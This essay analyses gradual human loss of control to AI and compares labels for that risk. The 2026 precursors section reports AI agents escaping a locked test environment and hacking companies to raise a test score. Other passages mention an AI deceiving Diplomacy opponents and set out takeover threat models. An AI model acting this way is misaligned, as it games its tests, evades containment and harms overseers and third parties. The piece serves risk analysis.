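Losses in one area make it harder to repair losses in the others. Voters might want the state to protect their jobs, but the state may depend on taxes from the companies that removed those jobs. The voters may also get their opinions from AI that those companies run. Eventually, people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", a phrase that *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) quotes from Kulveit and colleagues.

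Other writers describe different outcomes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how people could lose their jobs and then be unable to afford to survive. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people might stay numerous and prosperous but have no influence over where civilisation goes. That paper counts the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to get their influence back. This condition matters because people have often lost power to kings and occupying armies and later recovered it.

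### A state that stops living on wages

Suppose a country's government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion from taxes on wages and $20 billion from taxes on companies. AI-run firms then replace most of the country's workers. Wage taxes fall to $20 billion and company taxes rise to $90 billion. The government now collects $110 billion, so its budget looks healthier than before.

But the minister's incentives have changed. The government spends $1 billion a year on clinics that keep 100,000 people fit for work. Those people used to pay $12,000 each in tax, or $1.2 billion in total, so even a minister who cared only about money would have kept the clinics open. Now only 25,000 of them can find jobs, and they pay $300 million. The clinics will stay open only if the government wants its citizens to be healthy for their own sake.

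Citizens also have less power to press their demands. A strike that stopped half of all paid work for a year would once have cost the government $40 billion, or 40 per cent of its revenue. Now it would cost $10 billion, or about 9 per cent. If five AI firms each pay $16 billion in tax, the government would lose more revenue from one of them moving abroad than from the strike.

Next, the firms ask the government to repeal a law requiring a human manager to approve large decisions. The government's AI advisers correctly predict that repeal will raise revenue. The managers who would have objected lose their jobs. A later government could bring back the law, but it would lose revenue to neighbouring countries that never had such a law, and it would struggle to find people who still knew how to run the firms.

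*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state that taxes AI with oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have less reason to look after their people because they live on money that their citizens didn't earn. Its claim that most citizens of these states live in abject poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the government gives citizens a good deal of money and services but little political power. These two countries may be a better guide to a gradual loss of control to AI than a poor country, because people who live comfortably on state payments have no obvious reason to revolt and little leverage if they do.

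The paper proposes taxing AI use before governments lose interest in their citizens. Timing seems to matter, since Norway was a democracy with strong institutions before it found oil and has remained one. But a tax on AI would also make the state depend on AI, which is the problem the paper describes. The tax would help only if the law also gave citizens a firm claim to the money.

### Many small harms and one blackout

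*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different slow route to disaster. Under its accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI weaken society over the years until an event triggers an irreversible collapse.

Her example takes place in 2040. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Democracies watch their citizens as closely as dictatorships do. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust what they hear, so governments can't restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

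No single part of this story would end civilisation. The attack is fatal because years of damage have already weakened institutions that might otherwise have repaired the grids within weeks.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is much more interconnected, and that Covid-19 showed how fast a local problem can become a global one. But most economies recovered from Covid-19 within a few years, so the pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but not that their damage is permanent.

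The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe could end with society orderly and efficient, whereas Kasirzadeh's ends in ruin.

| | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulative hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | One very powerful AI pursues a goal that harms people | AI replaces people in the roles that gave them influence | Many AI systems do separate harms that make one another worse |
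| Decisive moment | The AI seizes control | None needed | A shock that a healthier society would survive |
| Outcome | Extinction or permanent loss of control | People survive, perhaps in comfort, without influence | Collapse |
| Main precaution | Strict international control of the most advanced AI | Measure people's influence and protect it | Monitor many sectors and share the findings |

### Whether people would notice and react

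The most detailed criticism of both slow scenarios is sociological. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh describe only feedback that makes matters worse and omit feedback that would slow things down. This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of rising risk allows for temporary recoveries. Still, people in both scenarios do remarkably little as their societies fall apart.

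Jedlička expects workers who lose their jobs to AI to fight. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Workers who lose their jobs to AI may be better at organising than these earlier groups, because many of them are highly skilled. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules on AI.

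These cases are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios still needed their scripts, and AI would remove that kind of leverage. Kulveit and colleagues also expect governments to use AI to keep order. A general who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, but he may not have that worry with machines.

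Jedlička is more convincing about differences between countries. The European Union has strong protections for workers, China's Communist Party tightly controls companies, and the United States relies more on voluntary rules. AI will therefore probably spread at different speeds, and people in one country could learn from what went wrong in another. A worldwide and permanent loss of control would require nearly every country to fail. Competition makes that more likely, though not certain, because a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals.

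Jedlička thinks the fear of losing control could itself cause a violent break between people who depend on AI and people it has pushed aside.

People might also fail to react because they like what is happening. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for ones that could give users false beliefs, make value judgments for them, or lead them to hand over personal decisions. In one pattern, users asked for complete romantic messages, down to the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending them, and apparently sent them unchanged. Some later regretted it, and one said "it wasn't me".

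Severe cases were rare. The most common type, the potential for seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may only mean that different people were sending in ratings. Users gave the moderate or severe conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

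Two of the study's four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and they are cautious about linking the two. The study measures what happens to individuals, while the scenario concerns whole institutions. The study still weakens the idea that people will resist as soon as AI begins to make their decisions, because some people ask AI to do so.

### Whether AI that obeys people would prevent it

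Researchers call an AI "aligned" if it does what the people responsible for it want. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that aligned AI would stop the gradual loss of control before everyone lost power. The leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the largest AI companies could ask a truthful AI where events were heading, and it would tell them they were about to lose control. They are few enough to make a deal to prevent it.

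Davidson also doubts the economic part of the scenario. If nobody earns wages, income goes to the owners of companies, such as the shareholders of the five AI firms in the invented country above. These owners are people, and AI could invest on their behalf. He expects power to end up with a small elite, which he considers a serious danger but a different one from humans losing control to AI.

Kulveit replied by asking whom the AI would be aligned to. If the American government's AI serves the state, officials will end up approving decisions that they don't really make. If it serves the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship. He also argued that ownership is worth only as much as the state's willingness to enforce it. Britain's tax office still collects money in the name of the king, who once had a large say in the taxes and could spend the proceeds, but now has almost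 no say.

A commenter on Davidson's essay objected that British kings did not lose their powers quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he tried to defy Parliament. Later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to Charles and James. This is a good objection to the idea that power slips away unnoticed, though the example still shows that kings can keep their title after losing their power.

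Ownership may also protect fewer people than Davidson hopes. Another participant pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in the leading AI companies. If such a company sells shares to the public only once it is very large, earlier investors will already have made much of the gain. Davidson proposes that the state tax AI, give everyone a sum to invest, and let them spend only the returns. At a 5 per cent annual return, a person would need $400,000 to live on $20,000 a year.

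Davidson then argued the other side as strongly as he could. Companies might sell AI that flatters users, because customers prefer it, and stop offering AI that gives unwelcome warnings. Leaders might avoid truthful AI because it makes their policies look bad. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, and Sharma and colleagues' finding about the thumbs-up ratings supports it. An AI that gives people what they want today might be aligned in the ordinary sense and still never warn them.

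One of Kulveit's co-authors described another way leaders might knowingly give up power. A leader could accept a hundred years of wealth and influence in return for letting AI take over afterwards. If enough rivals accepted such deals, the others would have to do the same to keep up.

### Whether handing over would be a loss

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's announcement of the paper, suggested that a peaceful loss of human power could be good. Aristocrats lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, and few people regret it. But the aristocrats lost their privileges to other humans and kept the same rights as everyone else. If humanity as a whole loses influence, whatever replaces it may not respect people's rights.

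Davidson argues more modestly that people are often selfish and incompetent and that a well-aligned AI might govern better. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* holds that people could keep control over the things they care about without controlling AI. Similarly, a patient who lets a surgeon operate hasn't lost control in any sense that should worry her, but she can refuse the operation or choose another surgeon. Whether people could still take back a decision seems a better test of lost control than how many decisions they have handed over.

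### Whether a sudden takeover is the greater danger

Davidson accepts that everyone could lose power even if researchers solved the technical alignment problem. He guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power in human hands or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, so he would rather work on those dangers first. A coup or a takeover may be impossible to stop by the time it becomes obvious, but he thinks people can deal with gradual problems as they appear.

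Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that disaster could come sooner in other ways. But in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he calls loss of control the default outcome even if people get through the first dangers, because those who hand more over to AI will outcompete those who don't.

Gradual disempowerment could also make a sudden takeover easier. If a government has already given AI control of its power grid, its weapons and most of its administration, an AI that does want power has much less left to seize. People who mainly fear a sudden takeover therefore have reason to worry about gradual disempowerment too.

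### How gradual it would be

Davidson's advice to wait depends on the loss of control being slow. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which democracy loses its substance over about thirty years. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the crisis comes in 2040, after about ten years of rapid automation.

Forecasts of AI progress have moved much faster than that. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a later update, the group reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again and that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident in them.

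AI that can do a job does not immediately replace the people doing it, because companies take time to reorganise, laws often require a person's signature, and somebody has to build the robots for physical work. But office work could change quickly, because a company can copy software in minutes. Much of the influence that people have over the economy and the state comes from office work, so if the forecasts are roughly right and other office work follows programming, the most important part of the build-up could take a few years.

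In the invented country, wage taxes fell by $60 billion. If that took thirty years, they would fall by $2 billion a year. Few people outside the finance ministry would notice, but voters would have about seven general elections to respond. If it took five years, the fall would be $12 billion a year, and everyone would know somebody who had lost a job. Voters would probably have only one election, and a government that needed three years to design and pass a new tax would have only two left.

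A quick change would therefore be easier to see and harder to stop. It would also weaken another of Davidson's arguments, that millions of AI researchers could use the years of transition to make AI better aligned. These researchers might work very fast, but governments and voters would still have to act on their findings. In *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), researchers told CBS News that the time to prepare is now.

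A faster loss of control would be easier to reverse in one way. If it took five years, former accountants, officials and engineers would still remember how to do their jobs, and most voters would remember a government that needed them, but if it took thirty years, few people of working age would remember either.

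## Which term fits gradual loss of control to AI

Writers have applied all five terms to artificial intelligence, but mostly to harms other than the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A term that suits AI in general may therefore not fit this scenario.

### Black swan

Kolt (2024), in the law review article *Algorithmic Black Swans*, applies Taleb's term "black swan" to large harms that unsafe AI could do to society. Kolt thinks these harms are hard to predict because it is hard to predict what AI will be able to do. One model failed at logic and maths questions until its developers trained it for longer, after which it got nearly all of them right. An AI agent that was learning the strategy game Diplomacy also learned to deceive its human opponents. People discover only the abilities they test for, so a system may have others that no one has found.

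This is a good reason to call AI's abilities unpredictable. But Kolt can list the harms: farming systems that cause large crop failures, drug-discovery tools that help someone design chemical weapons, and officials who act on false information from a chatbot. Taleb would call these grey swans. Kolt's five principles for regulators also suit dangers that people can name, since the first is to anticipate large-scale harm. The others are to use several unrelated kinds of rule, choose rules that can grow with the technology, keep experimenting, and give worst cases more weight when comparing costs and benefits.

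Gradual loss of control is even harder to call a black swan, because researchers have already described it in detail. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides AI catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have happened. It proposes that teams write detailed disaster scenarios and insurers price them, so that fewer disasters remain unimagined. American insurers already do this for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

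Kulveit and colleagues have written the scenario for gradual loss of control, but an insurer would struggle to price it. In the simplest model that Carpenter and colleagues discuss, the total loss over a period is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

where N is the number of catastrophes and each Z is the cost of one. Two catastrophes that cost $50 billion each make a total of $100 billion. If people lose a little influence every year and no catastrophe happens, N is zero and so is X, however much they have lost. The black swan label has the same limitation, because it applies to events and this scenario doesn't need one.

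The term "black swan" may fit one moment in Kasirzadeh's version of gradual loss of control, when an attack on power grids brings down a society that AI has already weakened. The attack is only an example, and the real trigger could be something nobody has thought of. It would then be a black swan even for people who had watched society weaken.

### Gray rhino

In the Fortune article *We asked the world's leading experts and employers*, Kelly Monahan (2024) considered whether AI was a gray rhino or a black swan for the future of work. Monahan, who ran research at the freelancing platform Upwork, drew on a survey of 1,900 executives and a panel of more than 20 experts from eight countries. Many of the experts chose the gray rhino, and the panel identified a number of gray rhinos, including automation, remote work and the falling value of wages. Upwork also found that 36 per cent of leaders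 did not expect generative AI to disrupt their workforce, and another 12 per cent were unsure.

Monahan argues that AI's arrival was fairly predictable because the technology dates from the 1950s. That is weak evidence, since for most of the following decades nobody could have predicted when a computer would write a usable report. The gray rhinos she describes also threaten employers who adapt too slowly, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about employers who adapt quickly and well.

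Gradual loss of control resembles a gray rhino because credible people have warned of it and much of the process, such as companies replacing staff, would happen in plain view. It is less clear that it meets Wucker's requirement that the threat be highly probable. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 per cent for human extinction from AI within a decade, according to a September 2026 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. That is a different disaster, but multiplying his estimate by Davidson's guess of one tenth gives roughly 1 per cent for a gradual loss of power, though the two guesses don't concern quite the same thing. Mowshowitz, who considers loss of control the default outcome, would put the probability much higher.

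Experts disagree so much about the scenario that calling it a gray rhino means taking a side. The term also implies that leaders who do nothing are ignoring an obvious threat, when some may agree with Davidson.

### Wicked problem

Suppose a city lets AI decide housing benefit claims. Waiting times fall from six weeks to one day, and appeals fall by half. One councillor says the service has improved. Another says people have stopped appealing because officials can no longer explain the decisions. The councillors accept the same figures but disagree about whether the city has a problem. This fits Rittel and Webber's first property of wicked problems, that they have no definitive formulation.

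Several writers have called AI policy wicked. Gruetzemacher (2018), in *Rethinking AI strategy and policy as entangled super wicked problems*, classed all AI policy problems as wicked or super wicked, and considered the most important to be developing safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies the term more narrowly, to steering AI research once AI does the research itself. Its reasons are that people can't fully define what they need, each attempted solution changes the problem, and nobody can fully test a safeguard before using it. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *The wicked problem of AI governance* blames an economic system that puts profit first.

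*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) checks its own problems against Rittel and Webber's criteria and finds that some don't qualify as wicked, because people will be able to test the solutions. Problems that directly involve human values are better candidates. The councillors' dispute is one of these. Engineers can test whether the benefits system follows the city's rules, but they can't test how many decisions people should make for themselves.

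In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) doubts that even the engineers' part of the problem has a final answer, because people's values are too unstable to give AI a fixed target. Großmann adds that well-behaved systems could still do harm together, since much of the danger comes from interactions among many systems and people. The paper therefore treats AI safety as a continuing task, much as Rittel and Webber said that planners never finish dealing with poverty.

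The super wicked version fits the scenario well. Time may be short, the companies that build AI are among those proposing solutions, no world authority can impose a solution, and the benefits of AI come sooner than the loss of human influence. But the label describes the decision governments face and leaves out whether anyone has noticed that a decision is needed. Rittel and Webber also assume that a human planner is in charge, however badly informed, but in this scenario AI may replace the planner too.

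### Slow violence

Legal scholarship has extended Nixon's term "slow violence" to AI's effects on human rights. On this argument, AI does gradual damage at three levels. First, people often can't understand a harmful automated decision or find anyone to hold responsible, although human rights exist partly to help individuals against the powerful. Second, AI undermines the reasoning behind particular rights, such as privacy and freedom of thought. Third, even a broad idea of human dignity may not cover the new problems.

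AI already harms some people. Kolt mentions biased tools for predicting which offenders will reoffend, and chatbots that have encouraged self-harm. The people with the power to stop such harm may hardly notice it. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, points out that closing a public hospital matters less to someone who can afford a private one.

Slow violence describes the early stages well, when clerks lose their jobs and claimants lose their appeals. It fits the end of the scenario badly, because by then ministers and company owners have lost their influence too, and nobody has to suffer in the usual sense. A person with a generous state income and no say in anything is hardly a victim like the families who drank Bhopal's contaminated water. If Davidson is right that a small human elite would end up with the power, slow violence would be a much better label, since some people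 would be harming others and profiting from it.

### Creeping crisis

*Study warns*, from the technology site The Decoder, called the subject of Kulveit and colleagues' paper "creeping AI development", but used "creeping" only as an adjective. The closest scholarly use is a chapter on personal data by Swapnil Vashishtha and Mark Rhinard in the 2021 book on creeping crises. In the 1990s a few experts and politicians warned about the build-up of personal data, and others dismissed them as scaremongers. Then convenient technologies such as smartphones, social media and online shopping together gave companies and governments detailed profiles of almost everyone. Scandals such as Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance caused outrage for a while. No part of government was responsible for the whole problem, and people had come to depend on the technology.

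With AI assistants in place of smartphones, this example could describe an early stage of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario. Gradual loss of control to AI also easily meets the first part of Boin and colleagues' definition, because societies surely value human influence over the economy and the state, and its loss would build up over time. Even a loss that took only five years would qualify, since Boin and colleagues allow a creeping crisis to last for months or years. Jedlička quotes Krook's forecast of a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy that ends at a tipping point. The rest of the definition requires precursor events, uneven attention and an inadequate response, and the evidence from 2026 on these is mixed.

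### Which incidents of 2026 count as precursors

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and the company paused its model training.

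The hack is a much better precursor of a sudden takeover than of people gradually losing control to AI. A precursor has the same causes as the larger threat, and the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't depend on AI breaking out of anything. A better-sealed test environment would have prevented the hack, but companies would still have gone on replacing their managers with AI.

The July hack and gradual loss of control may share a cause. Prevezianou, in another chapter of the 2021 book, argues that the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 was a symptom of a more serious problem, and that people who look only at a cyberattack's suddenness will misunderstand it. Competition may be the deeper problem behind the July hack, if it pushes companies to give their agents more freedom than they can safely supervise. The same pressure would lead firms and governments to hand over decisions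 to AI. But a careless company can make such a mistake without any rivals, so the hack alone doesn't show that competition caused it.

A letter from New York legislators is a more convincing sign, though it is not an incident. In the letter, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, they urged AI companies to agree on a plan for pacing development, with independent checks, because the technology was likely to advance faster than government could act. They added that this would not replace laws. Still, elected lawmakers were asking private companies to do what they doubted the state could do in time, which is a small loss of public influence.

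Most precursors of the gradual scenario would be even duller. A ministry might find that none of its staff can explain its tax forecast, or a board might approve whatever the software recommends for three years. Incident databases would miss such cases. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that these databases sort failures by cause and harm, and a handover to AI that saves money and pleases customers wouldn't count as a failure.

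### Attention and response in 2026

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. OpenAI itself endorsed the idea, saying the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

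In June, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had already gone further. He argued that the risks had arrived and that his earlier aim, laws requiring companies to be open about their safety work, was no longer enough. He wanted the government to require technical testing of advanced models, as it does for aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research as the dangers he wanted tests for. He returned to legislation in a November essay, proposing that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

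On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The tipping point he warned about was AI that improves itself without human direction, which is different from the subject of *Gradual Disempowerment*, although his call sounds similar.

Binding rules have come more slowly. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI. In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan negotiated a federal safety bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that Trahan supported it partly because of the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and foreign rules up to June and finds growing agreement on the outline. It also finds continuing disputes over definitions and scope, which have often delayed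 laws before.

Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, argues that international AI governance has too many non-binding declarations and principles, and too many advisory bodies without authority. He compares their repeated urgent signals to crying wolf. If a danger develops slowly, people may be tired of warnings by the time its effects become visible.

### Whether a widely discussed threat can still creep

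Boin and colleagues call a creeping crisis "an unrecognized crisis", but they also write that a society may recognise one and choose to live with it, because too many people depend on what causes it. The second description is more useful, since the first would exclude almost every problem that national leaders discuss publicly, including climate change and antibiotic resistance, two of the paper's own examples.

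AI received intense attention in 2026, but most of it went to other dangers. Hacking, biological weapons and self-improving AI all involve a system doing something it shouldn't. In the gradual scenario, every system could pass its safety tests and do its job well. The nearest thing to a response was an economic plan Anthropic proposed in June, which included wage insurance, accounts that give people a share of capital, and a larger safety net. These measures would replace lost income but, as the comparison with Saudi Arabia and Oman suggests, would do little about lost influence. The gradual scenario is therefore still a creeping crisis, even though AI risk as a whole isn't.

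The term "creeping crisis" fits less well in how such a crisis ends. Boin and colleagues draw on the idea of a focusing event, which briefly gets everybody's attention and lets politicians act. Chatham House (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too great, and says that international rules have usually followed failures, as nuclear safety norms followed Chernobyl. Its examples of an AI crisis are frozen financial markets, autonomous weapons that cross red lines, and models that turn out to be under less human control than assumed.

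These are all sudden events, and the gradual scenario might never produce one. A worse difficulty is that if people recognise a loss of influence only when it is nearly complete, they may no longer have the means to reverse it. After Chernobyl, the governments that negotiated new safety rules were still able to govern. Boin and colleagues say that creeping crises wear down trust in institutions and so weaken the response, but in their cases this is a side effect, while with gradual loss of control to AI it is the threat itself.

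### Polycrisis as a rival description

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. In Bales's model of AI risk, AI causes several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, which together do far more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. The total may be enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

The harms interact mainly by reducing a society's ability to cope. Suppose a government has 100 people trained to manage emergencies, and a wave of cyberattacks, a jump in unemployment and a disinformation campaign would each need 40 of them. It can handle any two. If all three arrive together, it needs 120, and some of the damage goes unrepaired. Bales also expects inequality to cause unrest, disinformation to make agreement harder, and the rich to do little because they feel few of the effects.

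Bales lists gradual loss of control, extreme concentration of power and takeover by power-seeking AI as three paths from these harms to catastrophe. He also gives a reason to expect bad results even from capable AI, which may do best at easily measured targets, such as economic output, and so pursue them at the expense of things that are hard to measure, such as wellbeing.

This is a good account of how the parts of the scenario reinforce one another. But Bales deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong, and compares his method to NASA's practice of identifying plausible failures without proving that they will happen. He leaves out most interactions that would reduce harm, though he mentions that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation. Something like that happened in July, when the hack prompted Altman, who usually favours speed, to say that society might need to slow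 AI development to give itself time to adapt.

Polycrisis fits Kasirzadeh's version, which includes blackouts, riots and wars, better than it fits Kulveit and colleagues' version. A country could hand over its decisions to AI while its streets were calm and its citizens well off, with no visible crisis, let alone several. The term also doesn't describe how much attention a problem gets. Creeping crisis is therefore the better label for the gradual scenario, and polycrisis is most useful for working out which losses would speed up the others.

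### What the wrong label would cost

A government that adopted one of these labels and took it seriously might prepare for the wrong thing.

| Label | What the government would probably do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Black swan | Build reserves against shocks of any kind | A steady handover of decisions without a shock |
| Gray rhino | Wait for experts to agree that the danger is highly probable | An unlikely loss that nobody could reverse |
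| Wicked problem | Go on consulting people who disagree | The point after which consultation changes nothing |
| Slow violence | Compensate the people whom AI has harmed | People who live comfortably but have no say |
| Creeping crisis | Tighten the rules after each incident | Handovers that go well |
| Polycrisis | Stop one emergency from setting off others | Loss of control in a calm and prosperous country |

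*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* offers an approach that depends less on which term is chosen. It argues that officials can't reliably rank AI threats in advance, but can work out what a government must be able to do across a wide range of them. For gradual loss of control, one such ability is doing essential work without AI. A hypothetical tax office that replaces 2,000 assessors with software could keep 100 of them to decide a random 1 per cent of cases by hand. Comparing their decisions with the software's would show whether the two were diverging, and the assessors could train others if the office wanted people to do the work again. They would also be useful after a cyberattack. However, they would cost money every year and seem to achieve nothing while all went well.

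### The six questions

1. What kind of thing does the scenario describe? A process with no decisive date. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". By that definition the gradual scenario isn't a catastrophe at all, however bad its result.

2. Who could foresee it? Researchers have described it in print, and company heads and ministers can read them. A manager who replaces one department with AI sees only a sensible saving, so the people who carry out the process may be the least able to recognise it.

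3. How fast does it build? Nobody knows. Bales assumes that people can still follow the changes as they happen, at least with AI's help. If change came within weeks or days, no term for a slow danger would fit.

4. Why do people neglect it? Each step is useful to whoever takes it. Kolt adds that AI companies don't pay for harms spread across a whole society, so they have little reason to prevent them. Hacks and weapons are also easier to report on.

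5. Whom does it harm? Clerks and benefit claimants at first, then nearly everyone. The last people to lose influence would probably be the ones best placed to stop the process.

6. What action does it call for? Finding out which decisions people could still take back, and keeping enough trained staff to do so. A government can start on this before experts agree on how likely the scenario is.
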